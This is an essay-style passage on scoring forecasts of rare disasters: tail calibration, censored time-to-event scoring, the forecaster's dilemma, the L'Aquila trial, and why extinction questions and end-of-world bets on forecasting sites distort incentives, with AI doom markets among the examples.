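Their proof mixes the true forecast with a small amount of a wrong one. Suppose the chance that a flood exceeds a given height falls tenfold with each extra metre, so that one flood in a million exceeds six metres. A rival forecaster gives this correct distribution a weight of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to a distribution in which one flood in ten exceeds six metres. The rival's chance of a flood above six metres is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. Yet the rival gives every possible height at least 99.9% of the probability it should have, so its log score is never worse than the true forecast's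 by more than about 0.001 per flood. The evidence against the rival would take at least 2,300 floods to reach 10 to 1. Reducing the wrong distribution's weight to one in a million makes the maximum penalty a thousand times smaller. If that distribution's chances fall off slowly enough with height, the rival will still overstate the chance of sufficiently high floods by a factor of a hundred, or a million.

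Even under the theorem, a strictly proper rule always scores the wrong forecast slightly worse than the right one. More moderate claims can also still be tested. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical users often want forecasts of something less extreme than the far tail, such as the flood height exceeded in only one year in a hundred, and scores can test such forecasts. They add that even then the scores may vary so much from case to case that samples of a practical size are too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats both cautions about models that make predictions from tables of data.

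This problem occurs in real weather forecasts. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three types of model for British wind speeds, from simple statistical formulas to flexible neural networks. They checked whether winds above a high threshold occurred as often as forecast, and whether winds that exceeded it were as strong as forecast. All three types failed, and greater flexibility didn't help. Penalising errors in the tail during training made the forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but made the forecasts as a whole worse. Choosing a model by its overall score would therefore tend to favour one that is less reliable for extreme winds.

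### Forecasts of when

Many warnings are about when something will happen, as in "the dam will probably burst within fifty years". At any moment, some forecast events will have happened and others will still be pending, and it is tempting to score only the forecasts whose events have happened.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 manufactured products, each with a lifetime made up of three random stretches averaging three months, two months and one month. The best forecaster knew the first two stretches for each product and had the right odds for the third. A pessimist and an optimist also knew the first two, but the pessimist expected the third to average half its true length and the optimist expected three times its true length. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only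 those products favored the pessimist, because products that fail early tend to fit a pessimistic forecast. The pessimist had an average error score of 0.237 and the best forecaster 0.315 (lower is better).

The remedy is to score every product, but only up to a fixed horizon. At each moment before the horizon, we can ask "Has it failed by now?", and each forecast implies a probability that the answer is yes. A forecast's total is the sum of its Brier scores on all these questions. If a product is still working at six months, the answer has been "no" every time, which counts against anyone who expected it to fail sooner. With a six-month horizon, the best forecaster scores 0.232, the pessimist 0.275 and the optimist 0.380.

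The choice of horizon can still affect how imperfect forecasters rank. At six months the optimist ranked ahead of a forecaster who knew only the first stretch but had the right odds for the rest. At twelve months the optimist ranked behind. Both rankings are valid, since the optimist was more useful to someone planning for the next few months.

Taggart and colleagues also proved that this method works for only some ways of stating a forecast. It can score a median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, but not an average date, because two forecasts may agree about everything up to the horizon and still have very different averages. A forecaster may also give some probability to "never", which cannot be distinguished from "later" before the horizon.

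For the dam, the warner's median date is 69 years from now and the reassurer's is 6,931. After thirty quiet years, both medians get the same score, because we can check only that both dates lay beyond the thirty-year horizon. Scoring the yearly probabilities does distinguish the two engineers a little by then.

In medical studies, researchers lose track of patients at different times. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the method to this case and state its limit. If doctors follow patients for two years, no score can check a forecast about the fifth year without assuming something about the years in between. Their method also requires that patients who leave be as likely to suffer the event later as patients with the same known characteristics who stay. A survey of dams would have to meet the same condition. If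 owners tend to drain the dams that look most dangerous, those records end just when a burst was becoming likely, and the remaining years without a burst make everyone who warned of one look less accurate.

Some earlier methods used the forecast they were scoring to fill in the missing outcomes. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, these methods sometimes ranked the true forecast second, and in one set-up they ranked it last of five.

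### Right early, wrong late

People who make forecasts of this sort also have a reason to exaggerate, because only a warning can be proved right before the deadline. Suppose the question is whether the dam will burst before 2060. Someone who says "yes" gets the credit as soon as it bursts, which could be next year, while someone who says "no" has to wait until 2060. Yearly forecasts have the opposite pattern, because they give the reassurer a small success every twelve months.

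Hoga and Lehmann (2026) proved in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that proper scores can stop rewarding honesty when forecasters receive their scores as soon as the event occurs and prefer earlier rewards. Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If she has a 50% chance of winning the match in the second game and a further 25% chance of winning it in the third, the honest forecast is 75%. But under the Brier score, a forecaster who values a reward after the second game 20% more than the same reward after the third does best by forecasting 77%, and a more impatient forecaster does best by going higher still.

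To see whether real forecasters do this, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as resignations. When the forecast was 25%, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and any-time events 17.1%. The difference remained after they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' records on the two groups. For events that happened 30% of the time, the typical forecast was 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if it wasn't.

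They attribute this to impatience, partly because forecasts seem to err in the other direction when a question asks whether something will not happen. That is evidence against a mere habit of giving high numbers, but it doesn't rule out a habit of expecting change too soon, which would raise the forecast for "it will happen" and lower the one for "it won't". Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, so we can only guess that the same bias affects warnings about events expected once a century. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that the bias is larger over long periods, because the reward takes longer to arrive.

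Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies and find a drawback in each. Organisers could make later rewards larger, but they would have to know how impatient each forecaster is. They could stop rewarding forecasts, but then forecasters would have less reason to take care, and would still gain reputation from early successes. They could correct the forecasts afterwards, but only if they knew the size of the exaggeration. Or they could ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and reward nobody until then, which Hoga and Lehmann think is usually best. For the dam, organisers would ask both engineers whether it will have burst by 1 January 2060 and wait until that day to reward them, but both may have stopped working by then.

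## What goes wrong when forecasters are judged only after disasters

Judging forecasters only after a disaster favours whoever gave it the highest probability. Suppose a dam bursts after a reassurer had put the chance at 0.01% a year, a warner at 1% and an alarmist at 50%. Judged on that day alone, the warner looks far better than the reassurer, but the alarmist beats the warner by 50 to 1. If the dam had held for thirty years before it burst, the whole record favours the warner over the alarmist by about 16 million to 1, because the alarmist's forecasts implied that thirty quiet years in a row were almost impossible.

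*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes how, if people examine forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy and skilful forecasters look bad. Journalists often examine forecasts this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers ran articles with headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" about economists who had predicted it, and people credited those economists with unusual foresight. Lerch and colleagues note that the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli argued in 1713 that even the most foolish prediction may win praise if a rare event fulfils it.

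### Why choosing cases by outcome breaks a proper score

A proper score rewards honesty on average across all possible outcomes. Suppose the inquiry gives the engineers Brier scores only for the year the dam bursts. An engineer who believes the risk is 1% will score 0.98 if she says so and a perfect 0 if she says 100%. Exaggerating can't hurt her score, because the inquiry will score her forecast only if the dam bursts.

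A milder version of the same mistake is to count every year but give disasters extra weight because they matter more. Suppose a burst counts 100 times as much as a quiet year. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states x should then expect a score of

100p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest when x = 100p / (100p + 1 − p). The warner, who believes 1%, does best by saying 50%. The reassurer, who believes 0.01%, does best by saying 1%.

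Lerch and colleagues explain the general rule, which Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proved in 2011. If g(y) is the true probability of each outcome y, and the score for that outcome is multiplied by a weight w(y), then the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y). That forecast differs from the truth whenever the weight varies between possible outcomes. Judging forecasters only after disasters gives disasters a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so the best-scoring forecast puts all its probability on disaster.

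It is safe to sort cases by the forecast, as a calibration check does and as Köppen did with Finley's forecasts. But if someone collects only the dams that burst and looks up the earlier forecasts, there is no general rule for how high those forecasts should have been. Even an ideal forecaster will have given most rare disasters a low probability.

### An extremist beats a perfect forecaster

To show how large the effect can be, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compared three forecasters. A third of the quantity's variance was predictable and the rest was random. The perfect forecaster forecast the predictable part exactly. The unconditional forecaster knew only the long-run average and always forecast 0. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

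| | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| **Unconditional** | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| **Extremist** | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best in the cases that would make the news, because very high outcomes are mostly due to luck, which nobody can forecast. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, while the extremist's averages 3.17 and so tends to be slightly closer.

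Stating probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's preprint, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), each forecaster also gives probabilities for the full range of possible values. Under the log score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, the perfect forecaster averages 1.22 over all cases and the extremist 5.90. In the highest 5% of cases, the extremist scores better, with 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30. The effect disappears when the quantity is highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most extremes. It is worst for events that are hard to predict, and Lerch and colleagues suggest economic and earthquake forecasts as examples.

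### US growth and inflation

The same reversal occurs with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared how four statistical models forecast US economic growth and inflation for the quarters from the start of 1985 to mid-2011. The simple model predicted each series from its own past values, while the four-variable model also used unemployment and interest rates. Each had a second version that let the economy's volatility change over time.

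The table gives the models' average scores for forecasts of the current quarter's inflation. The scoring method extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities, and lower scores are better. The right-hand column includes only the quarters in which prices rose by more than 0.98%, which are roughly a tenth of the total.

| | All quarters | High-inflation quarters only |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 0.167 | 0.214 |
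| **Simple, changing volatility** | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| **Four-variable** | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| **Four-variable, changing volatility** | 0.162 | 0.302 |

The four-variable model ranked last across all quarters but first in the high-inflation ones. For growth, the simple model with changing volatility was best overall, scoring 0.292 against 0.330 for the plain simple model (lower is better). In quarters with growth below 0.1%, the plain model did slightly better, scoring 0.654 against 0.659, and its lead was wider under the log score.

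With so few extreme quarters, chance could explain some of these differences. It less easily explains why all four models, when judged only on high-inflation quarters, appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, even though the earlier forecasts had less information. Lerch and colleagues attribute this to choosing the quarters by their outcomes.

### Weighted scores that stay proper

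People who care about extremes still need some way to find out who forecasts them well. The solution is to attach the extra weight to the question and not to the outcome. For floods, one can ask of every possible height z, "Will the water stay at or below z?" Adding up the Brier scores for all these questions, much as Taggart and colleagues did for moments in time, gives the continuous ranked probability score, the one in the inflation table. The threshold-weighted version makes some heights count for more:

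twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here y is the height the flood reached, F(z) is the forecast probability that it would stay at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The weight w(z) might be 1 above five metres and 0 below. Every flood, however small, still receives a score, so anyone who exaggerates the chance of a great flood gets a worse score each time the water stays low.

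Suppose the true chance of a flood above five metres is 10%, and above six metres 1%. An honest forecaster gives those figures, and an alarmist gives 90% and 80%. Lower scores are better. If the flood peaks at seven metres, the alarmist scores 0.05 and the honest forecaster 1.79. If it peaks at three metres, the alarmist scores 1.45 and the honest forecaster 0.01. On average, the honest forecaster scores 0.10 and the alarmist 1.36.

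In the preprint's simulation, the perfect forecaster ranked first again under this kind of score, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist (lower is better). In the inflation study, the simple model with changing volatility led again, with 0.018 against 0.026 for the four-variable model.

Weather researchers have adopted the method. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) applies it to forecasts from a neural network and a conventional weather model, so that neither can gain by overpredicting extremes. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) calls the method the most widely used score of its type, and notes that human meteorologists predicted extreme temperatures better than automated guidance did under a similar weighting of squared errors. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent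 scoring functions* (2021) supplied one.

Weighting cannot make up for a lack of disasters. Until a flood passes five metres, the honest forecaster in the example gets a small penalty every time, while someone who calls such floods impossible gets none. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 100 values from a distribution in which extremes were fairly common. They compared a forecast that made extremes too rare with a better one, an equal blend of that forecast and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted scores favoured the blend less and less often. This is because when no value passes the threshold, the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability gets the better score.

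Weighting scores toward extremes may help only a little, even when there are some extremes to score. A classic theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson shows that when one of two fully specified forecasts is true, the most powerful test for choosing between them is the likelihood ratio over all the data, which is equivalent to comparing their ordinary, unweighted log scores. For the two engineers, the only question is whether the dam bursts or holds, so a weight multiplies both their scores by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged.

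### Economists who called the extremes

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) studied people who had correctly predicted unusual events. It used a *Wall Street Journal* survey that regularly asked economists to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. About 50 economists took part in each round, and the study covered July 2002 to July 2005, according to a *Boston Globe* article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Denrell and Fang defined a result as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They compared each economist's record of predicting extreme results with their accuracy on all the forecasts.

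Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record in the survey, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most of the others expected it to be low. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

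Denrell and Fang's explanation resembles the story of the extremist. Extreme results are rare and usually preceded by weak evidence, so people who weigh everything they know seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single clue predict them more often, and some of those predictions come true, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with this.

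A post on the investing blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only three years and that the method itself produces the result. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between economists' success at predicting extremes and their average error, and argues that this would arise by chance. The objection is partly right, because anyone who often makes extreme forecasts will tend to have both more extreme hits and larger errors, whatever their skill. But for the same reason, a hit on its own is poor evidence of skill. The study gives less support to Denrell's broader claim that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence, because that claim would not hold for an economist who rarely made bold forecasts and was usually right when she did. The study also tested single-number forecasts of ordinary economic figures, so it is little help in judging someone who gives a catastrophe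 a 1% chance.

The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning of the financial crisis. Kling (2011) quotes the *Globe*'s list of his later mistakes. In January 2009, for example, Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he predicted that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115. Kling compares him to a bridge player who makes unusual bids in the hope of a big win, and who shouldn't be judged only by the hands where they work. But a list of failures also leaves out most of the record. FT Alphaville suggests looking at the reasoning, and praises Roubini's 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund for explaining how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system, an argument readers could have judged before the crisis.

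### The L'Aquila trial

Choosing cases this way can also hurt people who gave reassurances. In early 2009 a series of small tremors shook the Italian town of L'Aquila, and on 31 March a government commission of experts met to discuss them. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, publicly played down the danger. One reassuring idea was that the tremors were releasing energy and so making the town safer. According to Rosen (2014), a wiretap implicated De Bernardinis's boss, Guido Bertolaso, in planting that idea and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. About a week after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

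In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court found that the men had negligently played down the risk, Mackinnon (2014) reports in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, though many people thought they were punished for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge considered their assessment superficial and, according to Physics World, blamed them for taking part uncritically in a "media operation". At the appeal, the prosecutor pointed out that when one of the scientists asked the others at the meeting about the energy idea, none replied. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* quotes the prosecutor as asking, "Why didn't anyone object to this?"

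The appeal judges cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*).

One earthquake could not show that a low probability, such as 0.1%, had been wrong. If experts gave each of 1,000 similar series of tremors a 0.1% chance of leading to a major earthquake, and were exactly right, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one major earthquake. A court that looked only at that case would see experts who had thought a disaster very unlikely.

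The disaster is still evidence, and taken alone it favours a forecast of 1% over one of 0.1% by 10 to 1. But if it was the only major earthquake after 1,000 such series of tremors, the full record favours 0.1% by more than 800 to 1. Seismologists would need to collect the series that faded away, which prosecutors have no reason to investigate, as well as those that came before a disaster.

The claim that the tremors made the town safer is easier to judge. It concerns whether tremors raise or lower the risk, so scientists could have challenged it at the meeting, and its truth did not depend on whether an earthquake followed. Making that claim is a better basis for blame than the deaths alone. The final rulings roughly fit this view, since they cleared the scientists and held responsible the official who had reassured the public.

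The trial also brought attention to Giampaolo Giuliani, a former laboratory technician who had warned of an earthquake. He claims to have predicted the one that struck with his own monitoring, and the prosecutor spoke in his support. One success cannot establish that his method works. That would require a list of every time it indicated an earthquake, including the times when none came.

### How the verdict reverses

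Before the dam bursts, people see only quiet years, so the best score goes to someone who says 0%. If they then judge the engineers only by the day of the burst, the best score goes to someone who says 100%. The first result follows from Gneiting and Ranjan's formula with all the weight on quiet years, and the second with all of it on disasters. The scoring now favors warnings over reassurances, although neither engineer has learned anything new about inspecting dams.

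An inquiry can avoid both mistakes by choosing its cases without regard to how they turned out. It could, for instance, score the two engineers' forecasts for every dam they inspected over twenty years, whether or not it burst.

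## When only survivors are scored

An inquiry can score forecasts after every possible outcome only if someone always survives to hold it. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, before the first atomic bomb test in the New Mexico desert, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a wager on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. If only New Mexico had burned, a winner's heirs in another state could have collected, but if the whole world had burned, nobody would have been left to collect.

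Anyone who states a probability of a terminal catastrophe has the same problem, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster is scored whether or not the catastrophe happens.

### How the best report falls to zero

Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has probability p, and she reports x. If it doesn't happen, she gets her score. If it does, she gets her score only if she and the scorers survive, which has probability s. Her expected Brier score (lower is better) is then

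ps(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest when

x = ps / (1 − p + ps).

This is Gneiting and Ranjan's rule again, with a weight of s on the catastrophe and 1 on its absence, and the log score gives the same answer. Her best report is p, her true belief, if the scorers are certain to survive (s = 1), and 0 if they are certain to die, even if she thinks the catastrophe is 99% likely. If she thinks it is 10% likely and the scorers have a 10% chance of surviving it, her best report is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. How much she minds dying makes no difference, because her report doesn't affect whether she dies.

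Her best report is her true odds multiplied by s, which here turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 90. A reader who knew s could divide the reported odds by s to recover her 10%, but forecasters may estimate s differently. If s is zero, they will all report zero whatever they believe.

Suppose that both dam engineers, and everyone who might compare their reports, live just below the dam, with a 1% chance that any of them would survive a burst. The warner believes the chance of a burst is 1% but will score best by reporting 0.01%, the reassurer's honest estimate.

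Forecasters who think the danger is greatest are the most tempted to understate it. If the world survives, an honest forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and the forecaster may hardly notice the difference from a perfect 0. An honest forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

The discussion so far concerns what forecasters have an incentive to say before the outcome is known. Whether survival is evidence that the risk was low is a separate question, which would remain even if every forecaster were honest.

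### Extinction questions on forecasting sites

The Metaculus user jzima (2017) asked, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* In October 2025 the combined forecast from about 1,800 forecasters was 1%. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site's questions differ from opinion polls because they have objective answers and forecasters build up a record of accuracy. But an extinction question can add to that record only if the answer is "no". Metaculus bases all its scores on a proper rule, according to its *Scores FAQ*, but such a rule can't give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs when only one of the two answers can ever be scored.

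Some forecasters have noticed this problem. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader quoted a Metaculus user who advised assigning "the lowest possible probability", since nobody will care about the score if humanity dies out. The user called this advice "pseudo humorous", but the reader suspected that some forecasters took it seriously, and recommended relying less on Metaculus for such questions.

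Another reader replied that few people could expect to benefit by 2100. He gave Metaculus a 6% chance of still existing then, the forecaster a 1% chance of being alive, and, if both held, a 15% chance that the forecaster would still care about the points. The product is about one in 10,000, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the temptation to shade a forecast for points. He thought the problem was more serious over shorter periods, and suggested treating such shading as a breach of a social norm.

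Metaculus relies on a similar norm, encouraging forecasters to state their true beliefs where extinction distorts the incentives. Many probably do, since anyone interested only in points would enter the lowest probability the site allows, but we can't tell from the combined forecast how many have lowered their answers to score better.

In the notes to its question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open told forecasters that their answers might be evaluated in later years but would not affect their scores. This removes the reward for saying 0%, but also any reward for thinking hard about the answer.

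Forecasting sites can also reward dishonesty on ordinary questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that a forecaster could sometimes expect a better score by stating a probability much higher than she believed. They also found that tournaments that pay only the top few places encourage forecasters to distort their forecasts to improve their chance of a prize. Organisers can reduce these problems by changing the rules, but no rule can give a score to a forecaster whom the catastrophe has killed.

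### Why a "yes" share cannot pay

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a share that pays 100 costs 5, traders usually read the price as a 5% probability. On Manifold, a market that mostly uses a play currency called mana, anyone who thought the event was more likely than the price implied would have a reason to buy "yes", which would push up the price.

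That reasoning fails for extinction. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves "no" if even one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Anyone who holds a "yes" share until then will either lose the bet or be dead. A trader who thinks extinction is 30% likely will still do better with "no", which pays in every future where she can spend the winnings. She can profit from "yes" only by selling it earlier to someone more worried, which is a bet on other traders' opinions.

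But the price need not fall to zero. If "yes" costs 5 and the deadline is four years away, "no" costs 95 and returns 100, a gain of about 1.3% a year. Traders who can earn more elsewhere won't buy "no", even if they think extinction is impossible. So a price of 5 could come from traders who see no risk or from traders who see a large one.

The market's creator wrote that the great strength of prediction markets, their incentive for accuracy, becomes a weakness on such questions. The creator also noted an exception, because the terms count only biological humans. A "yes" bet could win if everyone had moved their minds onto computers by 2030 and Manifold still existed.

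A reader of Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets wrote that many of them "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". The description fits because when nobody can collect on a bet, its price mainly reflects the opinions of people willing to spend mana expressing them, and the richest count most. Kendiukhov also created markets that can pay, such as one on whether the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. But that market is about what Yudkowsky will say, so it could pay "yes" even if he turned out to be wrong.

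### Bets paid in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are fanciful, found a way for pessimists to collect on a bet about the end of the world. The optimist pays first, and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives. Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Yudkowsky in January of that year. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

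At first sight the odds imply a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and loses $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of doom, so he breaks even when 100 = 200(1 − p). But a debt due in thirteen years costs less than the same debt due today. If the optimist pays A, the pessimist repays B after T years and both discount future money at a real rate of r a year, the break-even probability is

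p = 1 − A(1 + r)^T / B.

For this bet, it depends heavily on r.

| Real discount rate per year | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Even these figures assume that neither side has another way to borrow or invest. A borrower doesn't repay a bank loan after the end of the world either, so a pessimist choosing between the loan and the bet need only compare what each will cost if the world survives. The probability of doom doesn't affect that choice. Nor does it affect the optimist's choice between the bet and another investment, since the same catastrophe would wipe out both. Caplan therefore called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. Steeper odds wouldn't help, because someone certain of doom who could borrow at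 5% would still prefer the bank to a bet that required tenfold repayment.

Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival.

Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet in 2024 and explained his reasoning in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought extinction by then was almost as likely as not, while Grilo put the chance at one in ten million a year. But someone who thought extinction was 10% likely could have accepted the same terms, so the bet is poor evidence for a number that small.

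Grilo had to consider whether Colbourn would pay. He assumed his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the period, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum. He expected to receive about 90%. The risk of default also changes the probability that a bet implies. At a 2% discount rate, a 10% chance of default would lower the optimist's break-even probability in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky from 35% to 28%.

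That risk is hard to remove without spoiling the bet. Colbourn considered offering his house as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. A third party could hold the money, but he wanted it in advance so that he could spend it before the end. He preferred to rely on his reputation. One commenter objected that someone who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to protect a reputation, so the most sincere pessimists might be the least likely to repay. Colbourn rejected this, partly because he thought there was a good chance of surviving.

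His motives also make it harder to infer his estimate of doom from the odds. Doubling the money in about three and two-thirds years amounts to real interest of 21% a year, while Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, though that rate might rise. He took the bet mainly to show he was serious and to get money to PauseAI quickly. He thought a donation in 2024 might help prevent the catastrophe and would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. Someone with those hopes might accept the terms even if they thought doom was much less likely.

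Colbourn later made a similar bet with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. He thinks these terms are much better than those of his first bet because his money will double in less than four years. He also argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. But someone who gives doom a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of having to live with the debt, and lenders may refuse. Colbourn had already failed to get a mortgage because he had no steady income.

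### Asking about disasters that leave survivors

Another remedy is to ask about a disaster large enough to matter but small enough to leave people who can settle the question. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* does this, counting deaths within a three-month period. A commenter using Yudkowsky's name objected that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. If so, the market mostly measures the chance that AI kills some 400 million people or more, but not everyone, and that Manifold can still pay out.

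The formula for the best report applies here too. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster on this scale a 10% chance, and thinks that if it happened, there would be a 20% chance of anyone surviving to settle the question. Then s is 20%, and her best report is 2.2%. For a danger that would almost always leave survivors, s is close to 1 and the problem nearly disappears.

Forecasts gathered in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suggest how much this varies. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave these chances of a catastrophe by 2100 (at least 10% of humanity dying within five years) and of a near-extinction by 2100 (at least 95% dying within 25 years).

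| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Near-extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |

By these figures, asking about recoverable disasters would work well for nuclear war and engineered pathogens but would miss more than half of the danger from AI. The figures come from the same kind of question whose incentives are in doubt. If respondents shaded their answers, they probably lowered the near-extinction column most, so the shares they actually believe may be higher.

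Even a definition of disaster that allows for survivors doesn't guarantee that anyone will score the forecast. In August 2024, lbiii (2024) opened a Metaculus question about whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000, and the combined forecast has stood at 2%. A "yes" could leave several thousand people alive, but they would be busy trying to survive and unlikely to update a forecasting site.

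### Asking a later panel

People could also wait, have experts judge how dangerous the period had been, and score forecasts against that judgment. A forecast of a 30% chance of extinction could then win even though humanity survived. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another as a faster substitute.

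In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the creator promises a poll on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The respondents will be philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and perhaps superintelligent machines. The market price was 38%, far above the 1% on Metaculus's extinction question, though only a few people had traded.

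One commenter predicted enormous hindsight bias, because people who survive a danger tend to think it was never very great. Another replied that people seem to have judged the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much of that bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but even a panel with perfect judgement has a problem, because it meets only if humanity survives.

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have an 80% chance of killing everyone. The honest forecast today is 40%. Out of 100 possible histories, humanity survives all 50 in which AI is harmless and ten of the 50 in which it is dangerous. If the panels can work out which kind of AI they faced, 50 of the 60 surviving panels will answer 0% and ten will answer 80%, averaging 13%. A forecaster whose score depends on how close she comes to the panel should therefore say about 13%, even though no panel has made a mistake.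 That is better than 0%, but only a third of the 40% she believes.

Another market, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to our survival*, is meant to correct for this. The organisers will ask experts in 2100 for a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It has two parameters, alpha and beta, which behave roughly like counts of past survivals and extinctions, and its average is alpha / (alpha + beta). Someone who starts with 1 and 1 gives survival a 50% chance. Learning that humanity survived adds one to alpha and raises the estimate to 67%. The organisers will subtract that one before settling the market, which returns the estimate to 50%.

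The subtraction works if the experts have learned nothing relevant except that humanity survived. If they have also learned how dangerous the machines were, their parameters may be large, such as 200 and 800 for a 20% chance of survival, and subtracting one from 200 barely changes the estimate. In the example with 100 histories, the average verdict would stay close to 13%, because the other 40 panels, which would all have answered 80%, never met.

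## Whether survival is evidence that the risk was low

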